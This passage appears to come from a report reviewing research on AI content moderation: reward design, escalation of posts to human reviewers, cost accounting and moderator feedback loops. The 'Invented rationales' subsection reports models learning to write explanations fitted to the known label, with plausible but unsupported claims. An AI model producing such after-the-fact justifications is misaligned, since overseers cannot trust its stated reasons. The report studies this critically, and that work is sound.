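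The reward has four equally weighted parts. Accuracy depends on whether the answer matches the expert label, format on whether the model laid out its reasoning and answer as instructed, and length on whether the output falls within a target range. The rubric part uses either another language model or human annotations to check the reasoning against questions about the task, such as whether the model compared two profile pictures correctly.

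Suppose the model makes four attempts at one post. The total reward is the average of four parts, each either 0 or 1.

| Attempt | Accuracy | Format | Length | Rubric | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, almost no reasoning | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right answer, long but faulty reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer, good reasoning | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Right answer, good reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

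Training compares each attempt with the rest of its group, using

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.18, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training discourages the first attempt and encourages the last. If the reward were accuracy alone, the three right answers would each have an advantage of about 0.6, and training would encourage an unexplained guess as much as a careful argument.

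The rubric seems to have helped on the first task.

| Reward | F1, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B | F1, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and format | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Adding length | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Adding length and the rubric | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Adding the rubric to the version that already rewarded length raised F1 from 0.54 to 0.60 for one model and from 0.49 to 0.61 for the other, Qwen 3. The margins of error are wide. Qwen 3's run from 0.38 to 0.60 without the rubric and from 0.51 to 0.71 with it. The gain could be real despite this overlap, and the improvement in both models is encouraging. The results are still modest, since both models had a precision of 0.54 with the full reward. If software removed posts based on those answers, almost half the removals would be wrong.

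Liu and colleagues say their method can produce classifiers "capable of surpassing average human performance", but they compare only models and training methods and report no human baseline. To support the claim, they would have needed to ask ordinary reviewers to judge the same test posts without seeing the expert labels, and score those reviewers the same way as the models. Meta's claim almost a year later that its AI systems made fewer mistakes than people is not a substitute for that comparison.

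The study is best known for claiming that reinforcement learning needs far less data than supervised training. Models trained with reinforcement learning on a few hundred examples often matched or beat supervised models trained on tens of thousands. The first task used 661 examples and the third used 200. If this holds up, a company could train a usable model on the labels its policy makers write in the first few weeks, without waiting months for the rest.

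The comparison may somewhat overstate the advantage of reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues chose the few hundred examples for their quality and sampled them the same way as the test standard. If the tens of thousands of examples in the larger set were noisier or less like the test posts, part of the advantage came from better examples. Either way, the result supports using a small set of careful decisions rather than a large set of hurried ones.

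Liu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning adds ability or mainly makes a model choose better among answers it could already produce. On the second task, a model with supervised training was right 72 percent of the time on a single attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 82 percent. When each model made 32 attempts and was scored on whether at least half were right, the gap was smaller, 77 percent against 83. Much of the gain therefore came from making the model more consistent. A few hundred labels may be enough to train a model to choose the reading of a policy that experts prefer from those it can already produce, but they are less likely to add a reading it would never have come up with.

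### Invented rationales

When Liu and colleagues rewarded only a correct final answer, the model's reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end, it wrote an almost empty explanation followed by "true" or "false". Its explanations also appeared to contain fewer factual errors, but only because they made fewer factual claims.

Liu and colleagues found a different fault in the longer explanations. Models increasingly wrote rationales to fit the known label instead of reasoning from the post. A model trained with reinforcement learning, without supervised training first, tended to ignore its instructions and go off topic. A model that had supervised training first wrote well-structured explanations, but filled them with plausible claims that the policy or the post didn't support.

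The length and rubric rewards work against these habits. Rewarding length alone isn't enough, since it didn't improve Qwen 3's F1. The rubric is more promising because it checks particular steps. A judge can check whether an explanation mentions the right exception and describes the picture correctly, but the text doesn't show whether those considerations produced the verdict or the model had settled on it anyway.

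These findings weaken any claim that a model has learned moderators' reasons. A label records only what a moderator decided, and several reasons would usually fit that decision. A model trained on the removal of "snitches get stitches" might generate the explanation that the comment threatens violence, which was not the moderator's reason. The model's label would be right and its explanation would look sensible, perhaps even to a judge with a rubric. The model might then remove the same joke from a friendly thread and leave up a harmless-sounding phrase that always starts fights.

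CHAIRO has the same weakness, because the model that generates its training explanations is given the label first. Mou and Wu check that each explanation names the right category and inspect a random sample by hand. These checks catch explanations that contradict the label, but an explanation can agree with the label and still be unrelated to the moderator's reason for choosing it.

Moderators' own records may also become less reliable as evidence of their judgement. In March 2026, Reddit announced AI-suggested removal reasons (PiunikaWeb, 2026). A moderator in a hurry may accept a suggestion that is roughly right, and a model trained on the log would then learn another model's reason as if it were the moderator's. Teams that train on removal reasons should separate the ones moderators wrote from the ones they accepted.

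One reasonable way to test whether a model shares a moderator's reasons is to have moderators write down why they decided a set of cases before they see the model's explanations. Someone then makes two altered versions of each case, one without the consideration the moderator gave and one without the consideration the model gave. If a moderator removed a comment because the thread was heated, and would keep it in a calm thread where the model would still remove it, the two had different reasons for the same decision. A model that passes the test may still not reason as a person does, but it would respond to the right facts, which matters more for deciding the next post than how its explanation reads.

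When a model writes out its reasoning, it has usually reached a conclusion before it gives a probability, so the probability is also close to 0 or 1, even for a doubtful post. This makes it hard for a threshold to separate doubtful posts from clear ones. Liu and colleagues' first remedy is to have the model reason about the post several times and average the probabilities. If six of ten attempts give 0.99 and four give 0.01, the average is 0.60, which reflects the doubt much better. On the second task, averaging brought only a small gain, and more than about four attempts added almost nothing.

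Their other remedy was to have the model make a first decision, answer factual questions (such as whether the post contains a link), and then decide again. On the third task, they set the threshold so that 90 percent of the posts the model flagged were real violations. At that level, the model found 5 percent of violations without the extra questions and 59 percent with them. The answers also give a moderator something definite to correct, which a fluent paragraph of reasoning often doesn't.

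### The examples the model always got wrong

To make training even more efficient, Liu and colleagues sorted the 677 examples for the first task by how Qwen 3 handled them before training. The model attempted each example six times. They called an example easy if all six answers were right, hard if all six were wrong, and a disagreement if the answers varied. These disagreements within one model needn't match the disagreements among moderators that Venire tries to predict, since a model can give the same answer six times to a post that moderators disagree about.

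| Training examples | Number reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.86 |
| Easy only | 566 | 0.79 |
| Disagreement only | 61 | 0.88 |

Training on the 61 disagreement examples worked as well as training on the full set. It makes sense that the easy examples added little, because the model could already answer them. Liu and colleagues report a total of 677 examples, but their counts of 76 hard examples, 61 disagreements and 566 easy ones add up to 703. If there were 540 easy examples, both the total and the 601 in the second row would be correct, so this may be a slip. The scores are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. The same model's best F1 on the first task was 0.61 when Liu and colleagues compared rewards, and they don't explain why it is so much higher here.

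Liu and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that removing the hard examples consistently improves performance, or their suggestion that these examples add noise. Removing only the hard examples changed F1 from 0.87 to 0.86, a difference well within the margin of error. The small set did well without the hard examples, but it also left out the easy ones, so its success can't show that the hard ones were harmful.

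Some of the 76 labels may be mistakes, and others may depend on context missing from the prompt. But these labels are also the place to look for expert judgement that differs from the model's. An expert who knows that a harmless-looking phrase is a coded insult will label it a violation, while a model that hasn't learned the code will misclassify it every time. If a company discards such examples as noise, it trains the model mainly on cases where the model's output was already close to the experts' labels.

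The training method makes these examples hard to use even when the label is right. If the model misjudges a post on every attempt, the accuracy part of the reward is zero each time and cancels out when training compares each attempt with the average. The attempts then differ only in their scores for format, length and the rubric, so training may favour whichever wrong answer has the best argument. The model can learn from the expert's label only if it sometimes gets the post right.

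Giving a model more attempts at a post can help it reach the right answer at least once. A model that is right 3 percent of the time has about a 17 percent chance of at least one right answer in six attempts and an 86 percent chance in 64. Liu and colleagues found that training with 64 attempts per post worked far better on the first task than training with eight, though they attribute this to more reliable comparisons between attempts. If the model never reaches the expert's reading by itself, somebody has to supply the missing knowledge, for instance by adding the coded insult to the written policy or a similar past decision to the prompt.

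Before dropping the hard examples, a company could ask two other experts to judge them blind. A team that produces a few hundred labels a week could review 76 posts in a few days. If both experts reject the original label, it was probably a mistake. If they split, the policy may need clarifying. If both confirm it, the model has trouble with a post that experts understand, and that post is more useful to the company than another few hundred easy ones.

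## Deciding which posts a person sees

However well a model imitates moderators, a platform still has to decide which posts the model handles alone and which it escalates to a person. This escalation rule largely determines how much human judgement the system uses. If the software removes a post without escalating it, a moderator who would have kept it up has no say.

Human reviewers can check only a small fraction of posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Meta's figures for 2023, when Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each post and worked 160 hours a month would get through about 19,000, or about 0.5% of their share.

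The person who receives the post may also have little freedom to use their judgement. According to *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small model for labelling content, companies write front-line rules to leave as little as possible to personal judgement, so that different reviewers reach the same decisions. Escalation and policy teams have more freedom, but they are slow and handle only a tiny fraction of decisions.

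### Uncertain posts and trusted rules

One common approach is to show reviewers the posts with the highest toxicity scores. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared this with showing them the posts the model is least sure about, those scoring closest to 0.5. They trained models on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and a much larger set from news sites. A simulated moderator who was always right reviewed between 0.1 and 20 percent of the comments.

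Their main measure of the strategies was review efficiency, the share of reviewed comments that the model would have got wrong. It determines how much the reviews help, because

combined accuracy = model's accuracy + (share reviewed × review efficiency).

Suppose a model is right 92 percent of the time and a moderator reviews 10 percent of comments. If 40 percent of those reviews correct a model error, an efficiency of 40 percent, the combined accuracy is 96 percent. Reviewing the comments the model was least certain about raised efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, this change of strategy improved the combined system more than switching to any of the better models.

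The advantage shrank as the moderator reviewed more comments, and eventually reviewing the comments scored most toxic became more efficient. The models wrongly flagged acceptable comments more often than they missed toxic ones, so a moderator working down from the highest scores would in time correct many wrongful removals. But a moderator who reads only the highest-scoring comments never sees the missed violations, because those have low scores. The choice of which posts to review therefore partly determines which kind of error moderators correct.

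A year later, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* to give moderators control before the model handles any live posts. Moderators write keyword rules that mark where they trust the model. The software acts on a comment only if the comment contains one of the keywords and the model predicts that it is toxic. The Reddit filter that removed "entrenched" would have done less damage with such rules.

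In an experiment, 240 crowdworkers standing in for moderators wrote such rules, which made the model's flags more precise. When the model's training data came from the same community, the combination also beat keyword rules alone. When the data came from somewhere else, the rules still improved the model, but keyword rules alone did better than the combination. Lai and colleagues also tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum without such limits. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many acceptable comments.

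Conditional delegation helps only with posts that somebody thought to write a rule about. Lai and colleagues accepted this because volunteers have little time and already ignore most comments that their filters don't catch. This limitation would matter much more on a platform where missed threats are a concern.

### Posts that people disagree about

A model can be quite sure about a comment that divides moderators. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, therefore trained a model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much people would disagree about it. They used news-site comments that at least ten people had rated, and calculated

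disagreement = 1 − 2 × (distance between the share who say "toxic" and 0.5).

An even split gives 1, a split of seven to three gives 0.6, and a split of nine to one gives 0.2.

The researchers use conformal prediction to decide when either prediction is too uncertain to rely on. This method uses a model's past errors to put a margin around its new predictions. The researchers set aside some comments whose labels they know and note how far the model's probability for each correct label fell short of 1. If the shortfall is 0.7 or less for 90 percent of these comments, the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3 when it assesses a new comment. If the model gives "toxic" 0.9 and "acceptable" 0.1, only "toxic" remains and the software decides. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, both remain and the comment goes to a person.

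If new comments resemble the ones set aside, the labels that remain will include the correct one about 90 percent of the time. This guarantee applies only to the average over all comments, so the rate could be much lower for sarcastic ones.

The disagreement score gets a margin in the same way. The comment goes to a person if the top of the resulting range exceeds a set limit. Moderators can choose a high limit to see only near-even splits, or a lower one to also see comments on which a sizeable minority disagrees.

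This gives moderators a useful control, but the predictions behind it are weak. With the simplest kind of margin, the range was about 0.64 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. A predicted disagreement of 0.5 could therefore mean anything from 0.18, near consensus, to 0.82, close to an even split. When the researchers set the main versions to catch 85 percent of the ambiguous comments, they also flagged more than half of the unambiguous ones. Flags based on the model's uncertainty about toxicity did somewhat better, and about four in ten of them marked real errors. Nearly 39 percent of the comments in the study were toxic, far more than on a real platform, so the method might perform quite differently in use.

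The purpose of escalation determines whether disagreement is the right thing to look for. Yadav asked the cheap commercial model discussed earlier ten yes-or-no questions about each comment and compared two escalation signals. One was how close the model's overall toxicity score was to 0.5. The other was the model's uncertainty on six narrower questions, such as whether the comment was a threat or an insult.

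The narrower questions were much better at finding the quarter of comments that divided human raters most. When a comment from that quarter was paired with one from the rest, the narrower questions ranked the contested comment higher 75 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the overall score, which is slightly worse than chance. The gap was much smaller on a set of 435 comments that Yadav also gave to other models, and Google's Perspective did better without the extra questions. But the commercial model's overall score worked better for reducing losses from wrong automatic decisions.

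Yadav's weights help explain how the two purposes can call for human review of different comments. If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, an automatic decision has the highest expected loss on a comment that about a sixth of raters call toxic. Leaving it up has an expected loss of 5 × 1/6 = 0.83, and removing it has the same expected loss, 1 × 5/6. When raters split evenly, removal has an expected loss of only 0.5. A company that wants to limit its expected losses would therefore send people comments of the first kind, while a community that wants its moderators to settle their disagreements, as with Venire's panels, would send them the most divisive ones.

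Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to find out what kind of disagreement a post provokes. They use the same language model to create five agents, each told to focus on one concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent decides whether to keep the post and writes a justification. Software then checks whether at least four agents reached the same decision and how similar the justifications are.

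Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in posts for which the agents give similar justifications but reach different decisions. For example, all five agents might say that a comment mocks a religion and mention both offence and free speech, but three would remove it and two would keep it. This disagreement looks much like value misalignment, because the agents seem to understand the post the same way. If their justifications also differ, they may simply have read the post differently, and more context might help.

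On 1,000 posts from a collection of rated hate speech, this method ranked a highly contested post above a less contested one 72 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for counting the agents' votes and 61 percent for using a single agent's self-reported confidence. The gains are useful if a platform already runs several agents, though five answers per post would be expensive at scale. The evidence that the method finds conflicts of values is weaker, because similar wording doesn't show that two decisions had the same basis. Wawer and Chudziak tested the method against raters' disagreement and had no moderators review the posts it selected.

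### When the review queue is full

Any of these signals can send posts to reviewers faster than they can handle them. Lykouris and Weng argue that fixed thresholds for escalation work badly because the numbers of posts and available reviewers keep changing.

In their mathematical model, posts arrive one at a time. The software can see only a post's type, meaning the features it is able to detect, while a reviewer can see how harmful the individual post is. For each new post, the software decides whether to leave it up for now and whether to put it in the review queue. It also chooses which waiting post a reviewer gets next. A platform can lose in three ways:

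- **Classification loss** occurs when the software knows too little about a type of post. It might leave up every post with a new slang phrase because reviewers have labelled too few of them to show that the phrase is usually a threat.
- **Idiosyncrasy loss** occurs because posts of the same type differ. If 60 percent of posts with the phrase are threats, removing them all is a mistake 40 percent of the time, even though the software knows the percentage exactly.
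- **Delay loss** occurs because posts have to wait. Each post that joins the queue holds up others, and a threat may stay visible or a harmless post hidden in the meantime.

Reviewing a post avoids its idiosyncrasy loss but adds to the delay for others. The proposed rule is to escalate a post if

weight × expected idiosyncrasy loss over the post's lifetime ≥ number of posts of that type already waiting.

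If the weight is 0.1 and the expected loss is 50, a post joins the queue when five or fewer similar posts are waiting. In a simulation where review capacity regularly fell from nine units to two, this rule did much better than policies that ignored the queue.

The rule uses limited staff sensibly, but it can treat identical posts differently. A post that would reach a reviewer on a quiet night may not reach one during a crisis. In a crisis like the one that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023, reviewers would be busiest when it matters most that a person considers a post's context.

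### Labels that exist only for reviewed posts

Reviewers' decisions also serve as training data, so the escalation rule affects what the software can learn. If the software never escalates a certain type of post, it receives no labels for that type, and training can't correct any mistakes it makes on those posts. Researchers call this selective sampling.

In a simulation by Lykouris and Weng, a standard learning method left up every post of a type that was harmful 95 percent of the time. These posts stayed relevant for 1,000 time periods each. Posts of another type were harmful only half the time but stayed relevant for 10,000 periods, so reviewing them seemed more valuable and they filled the review queue. The method leans towards treating posts as harmless when it has little data on them. It reviewed none of the shorter-lived posts, so its estimate of their harm stayed at zero. On average,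 about 38,000 such posts would arrive during the simulation.

This standard method does allow for uncertainty, but it considers only how a review would affect the post in question and ignores what the software could learn from the label about later posts. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for posts whose labels would be especially informative. The queue holds only one post at a time, so it uses little of the reviewers' capacity, but they review that post first. With this addition, the software learned early on that the shorter-lived type was harmful.

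A classifier might give a coded insult a score of 0.02, wrongly marking it as almost certainly harmless. An escalation rule based on uncertainty would never select the insult, because the score is so low. A person would see it only if users reported it or the platform reviewed some of the posts that its software had scored as safe.

Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers always label posts correctly and that how harmful each type of post is doesn't change, so in their model each label records a fact about the post. When reviewers disagree about values, the software instead learns the view of the reviewer who labelled the post. If it rarely sends posts of that type for review, another reviewer may not correct it for a long time.

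### Predicting when the language model is wrong

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second model to predict whether a language model's decision is right. Most of them work at Zefr, the company behind the earlier comparison of language models with professional video reviewers.

The language model receives a post and the definition of a category, and replies with one of four numbers, which stand for "no", "yes", "the evidence is inconclusive" and "the definition is inconclusive". It also reports its confidence. The second model, a simple linear one, learns from past posts with known answers to estimate the chance that the language model is right. It uses the reported confidence, the probabilities that the language model gave to its possible answers, including the gap between the two most likely, and whether the reply was that the evidence or the definition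 is inconclusive. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system accepts the answer, and otherwise it escalates the post.

The two "inconclusive" answers separate missing evidence from gaps in the policy. If a video lacks a transcript or its images are ambiguous, Bachar and colleagues would send it to a senior reviewer. If the guidelines don't cover the case, they would have the policy updated or use the case for further training. This division is sensible because a reviewer can't fill a gap in the policy by watching the video more carefully.

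These answers made up less than 5 percent of the data, but leaving them out of the second model clearly raised costs for two of Google's Gemini models, so they help predict mistakes. Before changing a policy because of these answers, a team should have reviewers check that the gaps the language model identified are real.

Neither answer covers value misalignment. If a video and the rule are both clear, but a moderator thinks the rule is wrong, the language model can confidently answer "yes" and the moderator never sees the video. The second model can't help, because it learns to predict when an answer will differ from the correct label, and whoever supplied that label has already decided whose judgement counts. Bachar and colleagues' text prompt tells the language model that it is "a meticulous Chief Marketing Officer". That may suit advertisers, but a harm reduction forum would presumably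 want a different standard.

The researchers tested the method on 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, covering hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and on Zefr's 1,500 videos. They compared it with simpler signals of uncertainty, such as a small gap between the two most likely answers. For gpt-4o-mini on the texts, the reported cost fell from $132 with the best simple signal to $38, and escalations fell from 331 to 148 out of about 900 decisions. On the videos, the reported cost for the same model fell from $37 to $22, but the method brought no improvement for two Qwen models and a Llama model.

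These language models are all old now, and newer ones will make different mistakes. When Bachar and colleagues had the models reason step by step, the models' confidence rose but did not become a better guide to whether they were right. This may well hold for newer models too, since it agrees with Meta's experience of models that write out their reasoning.

### Recalculating the saving

The fall from $132 to $38 depends on an unusual definition of cost. Rearranged, the study's formula is

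reported cost = (missed errors × price of an error) + (escalations × price of a review) − (caught errors × price of an error).

A missed error here is any wrong answer that the system trusted, whether it led to a wrongful removal or a missed violation. The last term subtracts the price of each caught error, but catching an error already saves that money by removing it from the missed ones. This counts the saving twice, so the result isn't what a company would spend on errors and reviews.

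We can recalculate the plain total from the published figures. The language model made 150 errors in the test, and always trusting it cost $127, or about $0.85 per error. A review cost 0.64 times as much, about $0.54, so 148 reviews cost $80. For the reported cost to be $38, the system must have caught about 50 more errors than it missed, which means it caught about 100 of the 150 and missed about 50.

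| gpt-4o-mini on the text dataset | Always trust the model | Best simple signal | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | 103 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 150 | 47 | 50 |
| Cost of missed errors | $127 | $40 | $42 |
| Cost of reviews | $0 | $179 | $80 |
| Plain total | $127 | $219 | $123 |
| Cost as reported | $127 | $132 | $38 |

By this recalculation, the second model saves about $4, or 3 percent, compared with having no reviewers. The published figures are rounded, so the total could be off by a dollar or so. The study's accuracy scores imply a slightly better result, with about 105 errors caught and a total near $118. Either way, the saving is much smaller than the reported costs suggest.

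The second model is still far better than the simple signal at choosing what to escalate. It catches nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews, and the plain total falls from $219 to $123. But the figures don't show that escalation greatly reduces the cost of moderation. For the other six language models tested on the texts, the same recalculation gives totals between $128 and $164. At the study's own prices, a company using any of those six would have done at least as well by trusting every answer.

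A review costs 64 percent as much as an error, so escalating posts reduces the total cost only if the model was wrong about more than 64 percent of them. For gpt-4o-mini, that share was about 68 percent, just above the break-even point. With the simple signal, it was 31 percent.

Bachar and colleagues also chose the escalation threshold to minimise the reported cost. Because their formula counts each caught error twice, it favours more escalation than the stated prices justify. Minimising the total without this double counting would send fewer posts to people and might save more.

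They say that changing the cost of a review relative to an error doesn't affect which methods do best, but their supporting figures contain a mistake. With the threshold and the errors held fixed, cheaper reviews can only reduce the total cost. The figure for gpt-4o-mini should therefore be lowest when a review costs 0.4 times as much as an error, but it is 78 at that ratio, 38 at 0.64 and 178 at 0.9.

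### What an error is worth

Bachar and colleagues based the price of a review on the reviewer's time and hourly pay, and the price of an error on the business a company would lose when customers left because of undetected errors. This is reasonable for a company to estimate, but it leaves out people who aren't customers. For example, a woman missing a post about the symptoms of breast cancer affects this price only if a customer leaves because of it.

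Assume that reviewers are always right. Escalating a post is then cheaper than trusting the model if

chance of an error × price of an error > price of a review.

Under the study's weights for errors and human review, asking a person is worthwhile only when the chance of an error exceeds 0.64, so the model must be more likely wrong than right. If the company decides that an error is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 0.32, and if it decides that an error is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.064. Only the company's view of how much an error matters changes between these cases, while the posts, the model and the reviewers stay the same.

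For a yes-or-no decision, even the 0.64 rule sends too many cases to reviewers. If the model's answer has a 64 percent chance of being wrong, the opposite answer has only a 36 percent chance, so reversing the decision has an expected cost of about $0.30, compared with $0.54 for a review. A company that accepted the study's prices and had reliable estimates of the chance of error would therefore never ask a person about such a decision. If the price of an error doubled, a review would be the cheapest choice when the chance of error was between 0.32 and 0.68.

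Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of getting an escalated post wrong, escalation must offer that much more improvement over the model to be worthwhile, so the break-even chance rises from 0.64 to 0.74. When a contested post has no objectively right answer, Yadav treats escalation as transferring the decision to a person with the authority to make it, which can still be worthwhile.

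A single price for errors also hides the difference between wrongful removals and missed violations. Yadav gives each its own cost and adds a flat cost for escalation. If p is the probability that a post breaks the rules, a review is the cheapest option when

cost of a review ÷ cost of a miss < p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of a wrongful removal).

The two judges whose costs produced different removal thresholds earlier show what this does. Suppose a review costs both of them 0.5.

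| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a missed violation | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of a wrongful removal | 1 | 2 |
| Leaves the post up | p below 0.125 | p below 0.50 |
| Asks a person | p from 0.125 to 0.50 | p from 0.50 to 0.75 |
| Removes the post | p above 0.50 | p above 0.75 |

The judges have the same model and the same reviewers, but they never send the same post for review unless its p is exactly 0.50. A post with p = 0.4 goes to a reviewer under the first judge's costs and stays up without review under the second's. The first judge's reviewers mostly see posts that are probably acceptable, while the second's see posts that probably break the rules. If either platform later trained a model on its reviewers' decisions, the training data would also reflect which posts were sent to them.

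An expert review costs more than a front-line one because a policy expert earns more than a front-line contractor and takes longer over each case. If an expert review cost $3 and an error cost $0.85, the review would not be worth paying for even if an error were certain. If the company valued an error at $10, a 30 percent chance of error would be enough to justify the review. A company that counts only lost customers will therefore tend to send its escalated posts to front-line reviewers, who have the least freedom to depart from the rules.

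## Using moderators' corrections to change the system

When a moderator overturns the software's decision on an escalated post, the company can just restore the post, or it can also change the software or the written rules so that similar posts get a different decision in future. In *Human–algorithm interactions in platform governance*, Zhao and Zhang (2026) describe a cycle of such changes at three Chinese "super platforms", which each offer a wide range of services. They observed the work and interviewed staff inside the companies.

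### Strict software and flexible moderators

Zhao and Zhang found two competing sets of priorities in the moderation workflow. The state puts social and political security first, and may punish a company for leaving up the wrong post. The company also wants traffic, which it loses by blocking posts that people would have watched or shared.

The platforms divide these priorities between software and people. They deliberately train the software to be too strict in its first screening to satisfy the government's requirements. Moderators then review its decisions more flexibly, with the platforms' commercial interests in mind. The platforms use the moderators' corrections to adjust both the software and the manual they follow.

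This is value misalignment, but the company created it on purpose. It makes sense to give the software the stricter aim, because moderators can release a post it has stopped but don't normally see one it has let through.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 posts are forbidden. Strict software stops 1,000 posts, including 98 of the forbidden ones, and moderators release the other 902. Software designed to match the moderators' own standard might stop only 150 posts, including 80 of the forbidden ones. Even if the moderators never made a mistake, 20 violations would stay up under this system, compared with two under the stricter one. The stricter system requires 850 more reviews and delays several hundred more people whose posts were fine, but a company that feared the regulator would probably still choose it.

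If moderators see only the posts that the software has stopped, they can correct it only by releasing posts. A company that retrained the software to agree with them as often as possible would therefore gradually lose the strictness it wanted. It can avoid this by using the corrections to improve the software's scores while keeping the threshold for stopping a post the same.

For example, the software might give jokes about traffic police a score of 0.30 and stop everything above 0.10. If moderators release 98 of every 100 such jokes, retraining should lower their score to about 0.02, so the software will let them through but still stop other posts that score 0.30. Raising the threshold to 0.35 would also release the jokes, but it would let through every other post scoring between 0.10 and 0.35, including some that moderators would have removed.

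This works only if a release means the post was acceptable. A moderator may instead have released a risky post because it was popular and the company could tolerate the risk. If the log records both kinds of release as "acceptable", the model will learn that popular posts are less likely to break the rules, when the company was just more willing to keep them.

### How the software changes the moderators

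The software also influences the moderators. According to Zhao and Zhang, moderators start with different preferences, and working with the software helps them better understand what both the government and the company require. One moderator might at first want to block anything political, and another to keep anything popular. After seeing what the software blocks and which releases the company accepts, both may settle on a position in between.

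Zhao and Zhang regard this as a benefit. They argue that earlier research focused too much on conflict between algorithms and human judgement, and that the software helps moderators combine the two sets of demands and make more accurate decisions. Their argument has some merit, because users gain little from a system in which decisions about a post depend on which moderator opens it, and a moderator who understands why the software is strict can correct it more sensibly.

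But "accurate" here means meeting the standard of a company that has to satisfy the state. A moderator who learns to apply that standard consistently may remove true and useful posts more reliably than before. Chen Lijia, the outsourced moderator who deleted the Chiang Kai-shek question against his own judgement, also learned what his superiors wanted. "We're just tools," he says in the interview, which China Media Project helped to translate. His only worry was missing forbidden posts, so he had little reason to relax a strict decision. Moderators elsewhere, or in more senior roles, may have more freedom to do so.

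Outsiders also can't easily tell whether moderators have come to understand a standard or have stopped resisting it, since both would make their decisions more alike. One way to tell is to see whether a moderator who disagrees can change anything. In the cycle that Zhao and Zhang describe, corrections do reach the manual, which is evidence against the view that moderators have merely stopped resisting. But fieldwork and interviews can't establish how many objections were dropped before anyone made a correction.

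Zhao and Zhang are less optimistic in their companion article on moderators' discretion. They describe "bounded discretion", in which moderators can decide some things, but only within limits that others set, and argue that moderators' inevitable inconsistencies become part of how the platform governs. They think this makes governance even less transparent. If one moderator releases a kind of post on a whim and the company adjusts the model to match, the whim becomes the platform's practice, and it may be impossible to trace where it came from.

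### Moderators who help write the rules

Colleagues can also draw one another towards a shared standard without software. For *We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything*, Roberts, Wood and Eadon (2023) interviewed 19 staff in 2020 at a mid-sized chat platform they call FanBase. Its trust and safety team of about 40 employees oversaw millions of chat rooms, many of which also had their own community moderators.

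The team had a channel for second opinions, where moderators had to get a colleague's agreement before deleting a very large room. Staff were expected to handle 500 reports a week, or nearly five minutes each in a 40-hour week, far longer than the Bilibili moderators had for a clip. The head of policy wanted moderators to act like federal judges, who decide the case in front of them but can also strike down a bad law.

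After the 2020 US election, false claims of a stolen vote began to spread in some of FanBase's right-wing rooms. The team debated for an hour or two whether to act against individual users or whole rooms. One analyst thought the team had been too lenient because it was afraid of looking biased against the right. The team also considered whether its own left-wing leanings were making the issue more emotional than it should be. It reached no real conclusion and, as the analyst remembered it, just warned some users. Roberts and colleagues nevertheless describe the debate as a first attempt at a company-wide misinformation policy, and say it included front-line moderators regardless of seniority.

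FanBase could use the team's disagreement because people had voiced it before anyone turned it into a label. A log of the warnings would not have recorded their doubts about the policy.

Such discussions get harder as a team grows. One employee recalled that when the team had about a dozen people, around ten of them could talk for 10 or 20 minutes and reach the same understanding without writing anything down. At 40 people, they needed a formal policy team. The staff also shared a strong motive to be strict, because white supremacists had used FanBase to plan a violent event. One employee said it was better to be slightly too strict than to have someone die. Letting moderators shape the rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the rules will be more permissive or that users will agree with them.

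### Douyin's community reviewers

Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, also collects judgements from ordinary users, but gives them much less say. A reporter for the Chinese business outlet Caixin joined the scheme and described it in Guan (2025), *How Millions of Douyin Users Decide What Stays and What Disappears*. After passing an identity check and a multiple-choice test on the platform's policies, she received 20 short videos a day and judged whether Douyin should recommend each one. Her dashboard showed 5.96 million reviewers. If they all judged 20 videos a day, they would cast about 119 million votes daily.

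Qiu and Luo (2026) observed and interviewed such reviewers for *Regulation by users*. They found that Douyin uses the reviewers to manage risk, sort content and annotate data, and that a system of algorithmic control selects them and assigns their tasks. The reviewers see themselves as custodians of Douyin. Qiu and Luo call this work "regulabour", meaning regulatory labour that benefits the platform without adequate recognition or pay.

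Guan's account suggests that some of the resulting labels would be hard to learn from. Douyin did not tell her why it had flagged a video, so she didn't know which suspicion to confirm or reject. She found about half of her first 140 videos too ambiguous to judge. Although the question was whether to recommend a video, many reviewers seemed to be deciding whether Douyin should take it down. A "no" could therefore mean that a video was dull, false or forbidden, and a model trained on the votes alone would treat these as the same.

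The majority was also sometimes wrong about facts. A video blaming a failed SpaceX test on a takeover "by Indian engineers" received 64 percent approval. Another, which claimed that North Korean artillery had bombed eight American and South Korean tanks, received only 41 percent, yet Douyin still judged it fit to recommend. The platform evidently considers more than the majority vote, but the reviewers can't see what else it considers.

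Douyin reviewers see how others voted only after casting their own votes. This keeps the votes on each video independent, although someone who sees the split 20 times a day may gradually learn to predict the majority. Paid moderators who see a software recommendation before deciding don't have even this protection.

### Do reviewers defer to a recommendation?

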